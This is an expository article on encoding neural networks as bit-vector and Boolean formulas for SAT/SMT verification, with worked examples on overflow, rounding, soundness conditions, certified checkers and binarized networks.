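# Finite-domain and bit-vector encodings for verifying neural networks

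## From a safety question to a formula over bits

Neural network verification means proving statements about how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some set. For example, a developer whose network reads road signs may want to know that no faint speckle on the camera image makes the network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Testing can only sample the possible images, and even a million tests without an error leave nearly all of them unexamined.

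Deployed neural networks run on hardware that stores every number in a fixed number of bits, often 8 or 32, so they have finitely many possible inputs and internal states. An engineer can therefore write the network, the inputs of interest and the unwanted outputs as one finite formula, whose variables are single bits or short strings of bits, and give it to a general-purpose solver. Finite-domain and bit-vector encodings are ways to write this formula.

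### What a network computes and what there is to prove

A feed-forward network consists of neurons in layers, and each neuron holds a number. To obtain it, the network multiplies each value x₁, …, xₙ from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum:

y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Networks for small devices often use ReLU-N instead, which also caps the value at N. A classifier has one output neuron per class, and its answer is the class whose neuron has the highest value, or score. Training sets the weights and biases, so they are known constants when verification starts.

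A property is a statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". Let φ(x) mean that x is an allowed input and ψ(y) that y is an acceptable output. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, write the claim for a network f as

φ(x) ∧ f(x) = y ⟹ ψ(y), for every x,

with ∧ for "and" and ⟹ for "implies". The best-known case is robustness. There φ admits every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given sample by at most some small ε, and ψ requires that the sample's class keep the highest score. The form is wider than that. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, also used it with two copies of one network, to bound how far a student's predicted maths score can move when only the student's gender changes.

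Solvers look for one assignment of values that makes a formula true, so a claim about every input has to be turned round. An implication fails exactly where its left side is true and its right side false. The property therefore holds if and only if

φ(x) ∧ f(x) = y ∧ ¬ψ(y)

has no solution: input allowed, network computes the output, output forbidden. Any solution is a counterexample, and a sceptic can run it through the network to confirm it. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the property is proved. The field's annual competition follows the same convention. Its specification files describe counterexamples, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain, so "unsatisfiable" is the good news. For robustness the forbidden part is a chain of alternatives, one per rival class: class 0 scores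 higher, or class 1 does, and so on.

### Solvers, machine words and numbers

A SAT solver decides whether a formula over true/false variables can be made true. It usually takes the formula as a list of clauses that must all hold, each an "or" of variables and negated variables. The clauses (p or q) and (not p or q) are satisfied when q is true, but adding the clause (not q) leaves no solution. Modern solvers give a variable a tentative value, work out what the clauses force, and add a new clause when they reach a contradiction, to exclude its cause. The underlying rule is resolution, which infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A chain of such steps that ends in the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, is a proof of unsatisfiability. A separate program can check this proof line by line.

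An SMT solver accepts formulas that also contain arithmetic or operations on machine words. In SMT-LIB, the common language of these solvers, a word is a bit-vector, a string of m bits. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) defines the operations on bit-vectors. Read as an unsigned number, the string has the value b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … and ranges from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1. In two's complement, the same string has its unsigned value minus 2ᵐ if the top bit is 1, and its unsigned value otherwise. The 4-bit string 1001 is thus 9 as an unsigned number and −7 in two's complement. Addition and multiplication keep only the remainder after division by 2ᵐ, as hardware does, so in four bits 9 + 9 is 2.

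Fractions can be represented as fixed-point numbers, where an integer n stands for n/2ᶠ and f is the number of bits after the binary point. With 8 bits total and f = 4, the integer 24 means 1.5, and the representable values run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) include the rounding and overflow rules in the definition of a fixed-point arithmetic. This is sensible because two machines with the same word length but different rules can compute different functions.

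In the usual 32-bit format, a floating-point number has a 1-bit sign, an 8-bit exponent and a 23-bit significand. The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their size, and the machine rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In 64-bit arithmetic with downward rounding, this sum is 0 when computed from left to right and 1 when the two large terms cancel first.

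Bit-blasting is the standard way to turn bit-vectors into clauses. It makes each bit a true/false variable and each operation a small circuit of logic gates. The basic circuit for arithmetic is the full adder, which takes three input bits of equal weight. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) defines it by two formulas. The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry bit, which has twice the weight, is 1 when at least two are. A chain of w full adders adds two w-bit words. A multiplier forms all w² products of one bit from each word and then adds them in rows.

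Each gate gets its own variable, tied to its inputs by an "if and only if", so the solutions of the clauses correspond one to one to the solutions of the original formula. Shaw and Meel (2026), in *CSB*, rely on this correspondence to count solutions. A programming error in the translator could still break it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) guards against such errors with a theorem, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when the bit-vector formula is.

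Bit-blasting discards the information that a group of bits represents a number, so solvers such as Z3 and Bitwuzla combine it with other techniques, as *Bounded Model Checking of RISC-V Machine Code* (2025) describes. Additions and comparisons usually cause little trouble, but multiplication is harder. For at least one elementary law, this difficulty does not come from the solvers' heuristics. Liew proved that any resolution proof that (xy)z = x(yz) for n-bit numbers needs a number of steps exponential in (n/log n)^¼, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The result matters less for neural networks, because one factor in each product of a weight and a neuron value is a known constant. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) therefore replaces such products with shifts and additions.

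### One neuron, bit by bit

The whole procedure can be worked through by hand for a neuron with one unsigned 2-bit input x, whose bits are a₁a₀, and output y = max(0, 5x). The question is whether y can exceed 6.

Since x is never negative, neither is 5x, and the max changes nothing. For the multiplication, write 5x = 4x + x. Multiplying by 4 shifts the bits two places to the left, which gives a₁a₀00. The other term, padded to four bits, is 00a₁a₀. In every column at least one of the two bits is 0, so no carry arises, and the sum is

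y = a₁ a₀ a₁ a₀.

The whole circuit now consists of wires. Four bits are enough because the largest value is 15. A shorter word would drop the number's highest bits, and the formula would then describe a different neuron.

Next comes the forbidden output. A 4-bit number y₃y₂y₁y₀ exceeds 6, which is 0110, if its top bit is 1 (the numbers 8 to 15) or if the other three are all 1 (the number 7). So the condition is y₃ ∨ (y₂ ∧ y₁ ∧ y₀), with ∨ for "or". Substituting the bits of y gives

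a₁ ∨ (a₀ ∧ a₁ ∧ a₀),

and this is just a₁, since the second alternative also requires a₁ to be 1. The formula is true exactly when a₁ = 1, whatever a₀ may be.

| x | a₁a₀ | bits of y | y | y > 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0000 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 01 | 0101 | 5 | no |
| 2 | 10 | 1010 | 10 | yes |
| 3 | 11 | 1111 | 15 | yes |

The property "y is at most 6" is therefore false, with counterexamples x = 2 and x = 3. In SMT-LIB the same question takes a few lines, in which `concat` joins two strings, `bvadd` adds and `bvult` means "less than" for unsigned numbers:

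```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 2))
(declare-const y (_ BitVec 4))
(assert (= y (bvadd (concat x #b00) (concat #b00 x))))
(assert (bvult #b0110 y))
(check-sat)
```

Suppose that only the inputs 0 and 1 are allowed. The input condition adds the clause (not a₁). Resolving it with the clause (a₁) from the forbidden output yields the empty clause in one step, which proves the restricted property. A real network has thousands of weights, long sums with carries, and an activation function that changes some values. For a signed sum, the encoding of ReLU-N used by Giacobbe and colleagues returns 0 if the sign bit is 1, N if the value is at least N, and the value itself otherwise.

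### Finitely many inputs, and far too many

A variable of w bits has 2ʷ possible values, so a formula over bit-vectors has finitely many candidate solutions. The safety question is therefore decidable, because a program can try them all. This holds for any activation function, since a function on words of fixed width is a finite table from bit strings to bit strings.

Over the real numbers, it is less clear whether verification is always decidable. It is decidable for ReLU networks with linear constraints, because fixing which neurons output zero makes the network linear, and there are finitely many ways to do so. For networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verification is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable, which was an open problem at the time.

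Trying every input is sometimes a good method. A function of a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) used brute force to establish the correct verdicts for several groups of small functions in their benchmark.

Images have too many possible inputs to check one by one. Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with 8 bits of grey each. If every pixel can stay as it is or move one grey level up or down, a change that nobody would see, there are about 3⁷⁸⁴, or 10³⁷⁴, pictures around a single sample. Pixels that are already fully black or white can move in only one direction, but even if every pixel had only two options, there would still be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, pictures.

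A solver can do better than enumeration because it rules out many inputs at once. A clause over three variables excludes an eighth of all assignments, and a few well-chosen clauses may exclude regions too large to enumerate. But short proofs are not guaranteed to exist, and verification remains hard in the worst case.

### A proof about which network?

A verifier can save effort by replacing the network with an over-approximation, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the network and possibly more. For the neuron above, it could drop the bits and keep only the fact that y lies between 0 and 15. This range is enough to prove that y never exceeds 20. The neuron also never outputs 7, since its only outputs are 0, 5, 10 and 15, but the range includes 7, so the verifier would have to return "unknown" for that property.

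Such a verifier is sound, meaning that whenever it answers "property holds", the property does hold. It is not complete, because it does not prove every property that holds. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "property holds" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that an ordinary search for counterexamples is also complete if it runs the network as deployed and answers "property holds" whenever it finds none.

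Soundness must also be relative to a particular system, and a single trained network gives rise to several. Henzinger and colleagues write f for the network and ⟦f⟧ for an interpretation of it, the function that results from choosing an arithmetic. ⟦f⟧ℝ is the idealized network, which uses real arithmetic without rounding. ⟦f⟧float32 uses 32-bit floating point. ⟦f⟧int-k is the quantized network, which uses small fixed-point integers of k bits, for example 4 to 8. In their definition, each quantized neuron takes a weighted sum of integers plus a bias, divides by a power of two and rounds down (a right shift in hardware), and clamps the result between 0 and an upper limit.

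The interpretations can disagree about whether a property holds. If the neuron's weight is 4.8 instead of 5 and the quantized version rounds weights to whole numbers, then at x = 3 the idealized neuron outputs 14.4 and the quantized one outputs 15. The property "y is below 15" therefore holds for the idealized neuron but not for the quantized one. With a weight of 5.2, the property "y is at most 15" holds for the quantized neuron but not for the idealized one. In floating point, the output for a weight of 4.8 is close to 14.4 but may not equal it, because 4.8 has no finite binary expansion.

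The deployed network is the function that a given machine and its software actually compute. If the device does integer arithmetic exactly as the formula describes, the deployed network and the quantized network are the same function, which is the main attraction of bit-vector encodings. With floating point, the number format alone does not determine the deployed network. Szász and colleagues treat it as depending on the whole environment, including hardware, optimizations and the order of additions. When that order varies between runs, they assign a set of possible outputs to a single input.

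Many verifiers nevertheless reason about the idealized network ⟦f⟧ℝ, because real arithmetic is far easier to handle. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the new version of the field's specification language, makes this choice explicit by requiring each query to declare a number type. A type such as float32 refers to the network as executed, while the special type "real" explicitly allows the solver to analyse the idealized network, even though the verdict may not hold in execution.

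The 2026 competition had to make a similar distinction for counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted an input that violated the property within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. Under the new rules, as Ladner and colleagues report, a counterexample refutes a rival's proof only if the output of a fixed reference program on that input violates the property without any tolerance. A counterexample that needs a tolerance of up to 10⁻⁴ on the output still earns points but does not refute a rival's proof. The organizers call this a compromise. For inputs very close to the boundary, the verdict still depends on which program runs the network.

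## When a finite encoding proves something about the real system

A solver that finds no solution has settled a question about a formula. The developer's question concerns a device, with its sensors, chip and software. The answer carries over from the formula to the device if five conditions hold:

1. For every input, the formula allows every output that the machine can produce.
2. The formula's inputs include every input that can occur.
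3. Every real violation of the property is also a violation in the formula.
4. If the formula covers a limited number of time steps, some argument shows that a violation, if there is one at all, occurs within them.
5. The solver's answer is correct.

These conditions are enough. Suppose the device can violate the property. Then some input leads to a violation within the time steps that the formula covers. The formula includes that input, allows the device's output for it, and counts that output as forbidden. The formula therefore has a solution, so a correct solver cannot report that there is none.

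Small mismatches between the encoding and the real system are enough to keep a proof from applying to the real system. For example, if the allowed inputs are all x between −0.1 and 0.1, the proof does not cover the value a programmer gets by typing 0.1 in 32-bit floating point, because the closest representable number is about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large. Szász and colleagues define the allowed inputs of a deployed network as the representable numbers within the given distance of the sample. They add that this is a simplification, because the verifier's rounding may affect which numbers fall inside.

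Ties cause a similar problem for the property. A rival class that is slightly ahead in exact arithmetic can tie with the correct class after rounding. If the software returns the first class in its list with the highest score, and the rival comes earlier in the list, the device misclassifies the input. But that input doesn't satisfy a formula that requires the rival's score to be strictly higher. Counting ties as violations avoids the problem but causes an occasional false alarm.

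The condition on time is trivial for a single pass through a feed-forward network. It matters for controllers and chips that run indefinitely, because a proof for 20 steps does not cover step 21 unless a further argument rules out later violations.

### Allowing too much or too little

A formula can prove that a machine is safe even if it doesn't match the machine's behavior exactly. Let R be the set of input-output pairs that the machine can produce, and M the set that the formula allows. If M contains all of R, the formula is an over-approximation, and a proof that M contains no forbidden pair also proves that R contains none. A counterexample in M may not apply to the machine, because it may be a pair that the machine never produces.

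With an under-approximation, M lies inside R. Testing is the simplest example, and a search that lets only 10 of an image's 784 pixels change also qualifies. Every counterexample from such a search is real, because every pair in M is something the machine does. If the search finds none, the rest of R may still contain one.

Verifiers usually build an over-approximation one operation at a time. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, define when the rule for one operation is sound. Let a be a description such as "between 0 and 3", γ(a) the set of values that fit it, f the operation, and f♯ the verifier's rule for f. The rule is sound if, for every set of values c,

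c ⊆ γ(a) ⟹ f(c) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

If x is described as "between 0 and 3", a sound rule for the neuron max(0, 5x) may return the description "between 0 and 15". If every rule is sound, each layer's result is a valid starting point for the next, and the final description includes every output of the network.

Such rules can be more precise than intervals. For a ReLU whose input x lies between −1 and 1, the widely used DeepPoly method bounds the output y by 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. The upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of this range and lies above it in between. A sign error that produced 0.5x − 0.5 would exclude outputs the ReLU can produce and allow false proofs. Experts used to check these rules by hand. Singh and colleagues built ProveSound, a procedure that checks them with an SMT solver and covers networks of arbitrary architecture. It checks the mathematical rules over real numbers, not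 the library code that implements them.

Many useful models are neither over- nor under-approximations. For example, an idealized network's outputs can differ slightly from those of the deployed network, so neither network's set of input-output pairs contains the other's. A developer can test a counterexample from the idealized network by running it on the device, but no comparable test exists for a proof.

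### A word that is one bit too short

Overflow can make such a model badly misleading. Four unsigned bits were enough for the neuron y = max(0, 5x), with x from 0 to 3. But most networks also have negative weights, so an engineer may switch to signed arithmetic and keep the four bits. A signed 4-bit word ranges from −8 to 7, so the sums 10 and 15 wrap round to −6 and −1, and the ReLU turns both into 0.

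| x | exact 5x | 4-bit word | signed value | y with 4 bits | y with 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0101 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1010 | −6 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 1111 | −1 | 0 | 15 |

The solver correctly finds that the 4-bit formula has no solution with y > 6. That result is false for the neuron itself, where x = 2 gives y = 10. Adding a fifth bit fixes the encoding, because a signed 5-bit word can hold values from −16 to 15.

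A wider word is not automatically the cautious choice. Suppose the machine keeps the sum in a signed 4-bit register that wraps. Then the 4-bit encoding is exactly right, y never exceeds 6, and the 5-bit encoding is wrong. Its counterexamples, x = 2 and x = 3, do not break the bound on the machine. The 5-bit encoding also lets us prove that y is at least 10 whenever x is at least 2, but the machine outputs 0 for those inputs.

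Other processors saturate, meaning they replace a result that is too large with the largest value the word can hold. On such a machine, both 10 and 15 become 7, which exceeds the bound of 6. The range 0 to 15 contains the possible values of y on all three machines, so it is enough to prove that y never exceeds 15 on any of them, but not to determine whether y exceeds 6.

For a full-sized layer, we can choose a bit width that prevents overflow by computing the largest possible sum. Consider a neuron that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and 8-bit signed weights. The sum of its products is at most 784 × 255 × 128 = 25,589,760 in absolute value. A signed 26-bit word can hold values up to 33,554,431, which leaves room for a moderate bias. If the device adds in 32 bits, neither it nor a 26-bit formula can overflow, so they agree on every input.

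### From one network to a similar one

Verifiers that analyze the idealized network rely on the deployed one being close to it. Henzinger and colleagues write this assumption as ⟦f⟧float32 ≈ ⟦f⟧ℝ. The ≈ doesn't specify how close the two must be, but for classifiers there is a simple answer.

Let f and g be two networks whose scores differ by at most d, for every class and every allowed input. Let c be the class that f chooses, and m its margin, the score of c minus the highest score of any other class. For any rival class j,

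g_c − g_j ≥ (f_c − d) − (f_j + d) = (f_c − f_j) − 2d ≥ m − 2d.

If m exceeds 2d, the right-hand side is positive and g also chooses c. With a margin of 0.30 and d = 0.10, class c still leads by at least 0.10 in g. With the same d, a margin of 0.15 is too small to guarantee that g chooses c, because scores of 0.60 and 0.45 in f could become 0.50 and 0.55 in g, and the rival would win.

To use this score rule, the verifier must forbid any output in which some rival comes within 2d of c, not just those in which a rival scores at least as high as c. If the solver then finds no solution for f, the classification holds for g too. Some inputs with small margins will fail this stricter test even though both networks classify them correctly.

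The difficult part is establishing d. If each value entering a weighted sum with exact weights is off by at most e, the output is off by at most e(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + r, where r is the error from rounding the sum. The ReLU does not increase this error. For the 5x neuron, an error of 0.01 in the input can become 0.05 in the output. After ten layers that each multiply the error by 5, the worst-case factor is 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. Actual errors are usually far smaller because many cancel, but a proof needs a bound that holds for every input, so deep networks require a finer analysis.

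Measuring the difference on a few thousand samples does not bound it. Giacobbe and colleagues found image classifiers whose robustness verdicts depended on the number of bits, and Szász and colleagues built networks whose deployed behaviour differs from the idealized one by as much as an attacker likes. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests either modelling floating-point details in both the verifier and the deployed implementation or using quantized networks. Szász and colleagues also consider fixed-point arithmetic promising, since its rounding error has a known bound. If the device follows the formula's integer arithmetic exactly, d is zero and the score rule is not needed.

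### Between the points of a grid

A finite formula can also omit some of the real inputs. If the real inputs are continuous and the formula includes only values in steps of h, the solver does not check the infinitely many inputs between those values. A second rule gives the conditions under which a property proved for the included values also holds for the inputs between them.

Fix the sample's class c and let m(x) be its margin at input x, which is negative where another class wins. Measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any single coordinate, known as the maximum norm. Assume that m changes by at most L per unit of this distance. In a grid with spacing h that covers the whole region, every point x has a grid point p at most h/2 away in each coordinate. Hence

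m(x) ≥ m(p) − Lh/2,

and if the margin exceeds Lh/2 at every grid point, c wins everywhere. For L = 10 and h = 0.01, the threshold is 0.05. Grid margins of 0.06 guarantee at least 0.01 in between. With margins of 0.04, the bound allows −0.01 at the midpoint, so a misclassification may be hiding there.

The number L is a Lipschitz constant. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use such constants to approximate the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified input. They prove that finitely many evenly spaced inputs are enough to do this, with an error that depends on the spacing. Their constants apply to individual class scores. If every score changes by at most K per unit of input distance, the margin between two scores changes by at most 2K, so L = 2K is safe. All the image classifiers they studied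 have such constants, but tight values are hard to find, and a needlessly large L requires a very fine grid.

A quantized network on continuous inputs has no useful Lipschitz constant. When its arithmetic rounds down to multiples of 1/16, an arbitrarily small change in input can move a value by 1/16. The grid rule therefore applies to the idealized network, and the score rule extends the result to the quantized or deployed one. Together they require the idealized network's margin to exceed Lh/2 + 2d at every grid point, which is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 with the numbers used so far.

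In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) present an early verification tool that uses the SMT solver Z3 to search the region around an image in fixed steps, which they call manipulations. They justify the steps by noting that images consist of 8-bit pixels. They also prove that if the steps are minimal and the search finds no class change, the entire region is safe. A step is minimal if every point along it has the same class as at least one of its endpoints.

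Searching the end points cannot establish this condition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, so they refine the steps from layer to layer instead. The grid rule gives a condition that can be checked if L is known. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes the same connection, reporting that follow-up work used Lipschitz constants to guarantee minimality.

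One of their experiments shows the gap. A small network with two inputs classified points as above or below a curve with more than 99% accuracy. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), the tool took steps of 1 in each direction, giving a grid of nine points. All nine had the same class, so the network passed the test at the input layer, although the class changed inside the region. By the grid rule, at least one of the nine margins must have been L/2 or less. The tool found a class change only when it continued the search in the first hidden layer.

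For MNIST, the search began in a hidden layer with 21,632 neurons. The tool selected at most 150 of them and raised or lowered their values by 1. For images with up to 40 such changes, it went through all the layers and reported the network safe. The 8-bit argument does not support this verdict, because hidden values in this network are not whole numbers. 8-bit images produce only finitely many hidden values, but these need not be 1 apart. Without a margin condition, the verdict covers the combinations the tool tried and provides little evidence about the values in between or the neurons left out.

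Anyone can check the misclassifications that the tool found, however, by running the altered images through the network. In one case, the network classified an altered image of a stop sign as a 30 speed limit sign with a confidence of 0.79. But if an altered pixel's value lies between two grey levels, no 8-bit image can contain it, so the developer has to round the image and run it again.

8-bit images are the true input domain when the claim is about the files or arrays that reach the network. Every pixel is then a whole number from 0 to 255, so a formula that allows all of these values leaves no gaps and needs no Lipschitz constant. A search in steps of ten grey levels still leaves gaps. A formula that starts after the software has resized the image does too, because resizing averages several pixels and produces new values. In that case, the formula needs to include the resizing.

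Claims about a scene are harder to prove. If a developer photographs a road sign at every whole degree from 0 to 10 and checks the eleven images, the camera will probably produce an image at 3.5 degrees that is not among them, even though it too consists of 8-bit pixels. One solution is to prove that every angle in the range produces an image in a set the solver has covered. Another is to apply the grid rule to the angle. If the margin changes by at most 0.2 per degree, a spacing of one degree requires a margin above 0.1 at each checked angle. If the camera's rounding shifts each score by at most d, the margin must instead exceed 0.1 + 4d, because rounding can affect both the checked image and the unchecked one.

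### Declared assumptions and checked answers

Two recent projects deal with the conditions on arithmetic and on the solver by writing down what a proof relies on. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for neural networks inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a small kernel that checks every proof. A developer defines the network once, and TorchLean translates it into a graph of basic operations. Running the network, computing bounds and proving theorems all refer to this graph, with the aim of avoiding mistakes when a network is transferred from one program to another. For example, if the transfer changes the padding around images, a robustness certificate may be valid for the altered network but not apply to the original.

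Every theorem in TorchLean specifies its arithmetic, for instance ⟦G⟧ℝ for real numbers. TorchLean has two versions of 32-bit floating point. IEEE32Exec defines each basic operation down to the bits, including infinities and signed zeros. FP32, which is easier to reason about, computes the exact real result and then rounds it. George and colleagues prove that the two agree as long as no value overflows or becomes undefined. They also prove error bounds for single operations and combine them across the graph, which is one way to obtain the d of the score rule.

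In TorchLean, the link to the hardware remains an assumption, named `RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec`. It requires the machine's ReLU, and its additions and multiplications of finite numbers, to give the same results as the bit-level model. It must also specify the rounding mode, the treatment of very small numbers, fused operations and the order of sums. Proving the assumption for a particular chip is future work, but engineers can use it to decide what to test. On a graphics processor whose order of addition varies between runs, there may be no single result to match, and TorchLean offers a deterministic mode only for some operations.

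The TorchLean experiments are small. For a linear classifier of 8 × 8 digit images, Lean's checker certified 318 of 360 test images against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, and the classifier was correct on 349. On a set of 30 MNIST problems, the methods implemented in Lean proved up to 6, while an external program produced bounds for 13. External bounds become TorchLean results only after the Lean checker has replayed them. For this set, the checker used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose workings the kernel cannot inspect, so the results still depend partly on trusting the runtime. Bit-level arithmetic is also slow. One stage of a controller search took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec.

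*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) addresses the correctness of the solver, using Marabou, a verifier for idealized ReLU networks. When Marabou finds no counterexample, it can produce a tree-shaped certificate. Each branching point divides the problem into cases, usually according to whether a certain ReLU outputs zero or passes its input on. Each leaf lists multipliers which show that the linear constraints of that case contradict each other.

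In their example, the output is y = 2f₂ − f₁, where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of two ReLU neurons, and the question is whether y can lie between 4 and 5. In the case where f₂ is zero, the constraints include

2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0, −f₂ ≥ 0, f₁ ≥ 0, y − 4 ≥ 0.

Multiplying the four constraints by 1, 2, 1 and 1 and adding their left-hand sides cancels all the variables and leaves −4. This case is therefore impossible, because one of the terms is zero and the other three are non-negative, so their sum cannot be negative. The other case has a similar certificate. Finding good cases and multipliers may require a sophisticated solver, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a test that the cases cover everything.

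Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used it to prove that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the original problem has no solution. An error in Marabou can still produce a bad certificate, but the checker will not accept a false conclusion. It accepted all 276 certificates tested for a network that predicts vehicle collisions, which had 137 ReLU neurons, and all 180 for a robot controller with 32. Checking took about 25 and 27 seconds on average, between four and five times as long as Marabou had needed to solve the problems. An earlier C++ checker took a few hundredths of a second at most, but it has not been proved correct and uses floating-point numbers.

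Imandra calculates with exact numbers, which removes rounding errors from the check, but the certificate still applies to the idealized network. Szász and colleagues stress that exact arithmetic in the verifier does not make the proof hold for a deployed network that rounds. To extend the proof to that network, a developer needs either a bound, such as the d in the score rule, or a formula that describes the machine's arithmetic.

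## Binarized networks as Boolean formulas

A machine's arithmetic is easiest to express as a formula when the numbers are single bits. In a binarized network, each weight and hidden neuron takes one of two values, usually −1 and +1. These networks need little memory and run on fast bit operations, so engineers use them on small devices. Binarized networks also suit SAT solvers, because a neuron's output depends only on how many of its inputs agree with their weights.

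### A neuron as a counting test

Consider a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, weights +1, −1 and +1, and bias 0. It fires (outputs +1) if x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0 and outputs −1 otherwise.

Each of the three terms is +1 if its input and weight have the same sign, and −1 otherwise. If t terms are +1, the sum is t − (3 − t) = 2t − 3, which is at least 0 exactly when t is 2 or 3. If +1 means "true" and −1 means "false", t is the number of true statements among "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃", so the neuron fires exactly when at least two of them are true.

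| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ − x₂ + x₃ | true statements | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In general, a neuron with n inputs has the sum 2t − n, so the sum reaches a bound C exactly when t is at least (C + n)/2. Some papers use the neuron values 0 and 1 instead. Then −x₂ equals "not x₂" minus 1, and the same weights and bias give the test "at least one", so the encoding has to match the convention the network uses.

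Most binarized networks also apply batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each neuron's sum before the network takes its sign. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, show that this step disappears into the threshold. Let y be the weighted sum plus the bias b. Batch normalization computes

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from training, and α and γ are trained constants. The neuron fires if z ≥ 0. For positive α, this is the same as

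w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ μ − b − σγ/α.

The left side is always a whole number, so the encoder can round the right side up without changing the neuron's output. In one of the paper's examples, the weights are +1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side is about −1.27, which rounds up to −1. With n = 2, t must be at least 0.5, so the neuron fires when at least one of "x₁" and "not x₂" is true. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the encoder rounds down instead. If α is 0, the output is constant.

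### Clauses for a counter

A SAT solver requires this test to be written as clauses. Listing them directly takes six clauses for "at least two of three". Three require every pair of statements to contain a true one if the neuron fires, and three require every pair to contain a false one if it does not. The same method would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses for "at least 50 of 100".

A counter circuit avoids this by adding helper variables. Let l₁, …, lₘ be the statements and C the threshold, and let r(i, j) mean "at least j of the first i statements are true". This holds if j of them were already true before the i-th, or if the i-th is true and j − 1 were true before it:

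r(i, j) ⟺ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)).

For j = 1, the bracket is lᵢ. The base cases are r(1, 1) = l₁ and r(1, j) = false for every j > 1. The last variable, r(m, C), is the neuron's output.

The starting values take C + 1 clauses. Each further statement takes three clauses for j = 1 and four for each larger j up to C, or 4C − 1 in total. Two more clauses connect r(m, C) to the variable for the output, so one neuron needs

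(C + 1) + (m − 1)(4C − 1) + 2

clauses. That is 19 for the example neuron, which is worse than the direct list, but only 19,754 for "at least 50 of 100". A layer of 100 such neurons takes nearly two million clauses. The size grows roughly with the product of m and C, so neurons with few inputs or low thresholds are much cheaper to encode.

### The first exact encoding of a deep network

Narodytska and colleagues used these counters to build what they describe as the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep neural network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently proposed another encoding while Narodytska's paper was under review.

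The encoding follows the network's block structure. An internal block computes weighted sums, applies batch normalization and takes signs, so it turns one string of bits into another. The output block computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Comparing two scores is again a counting test, because a neuron's contributions cancel when both classes give it the same weight and differ by twice its value when the weights differ. The robustness formula combines the encodings of all the blocks with the usual conditions on the input and output. A similar formula can check whether two binarized networks agree on every input, by giving both the same input and requiring different outputs.

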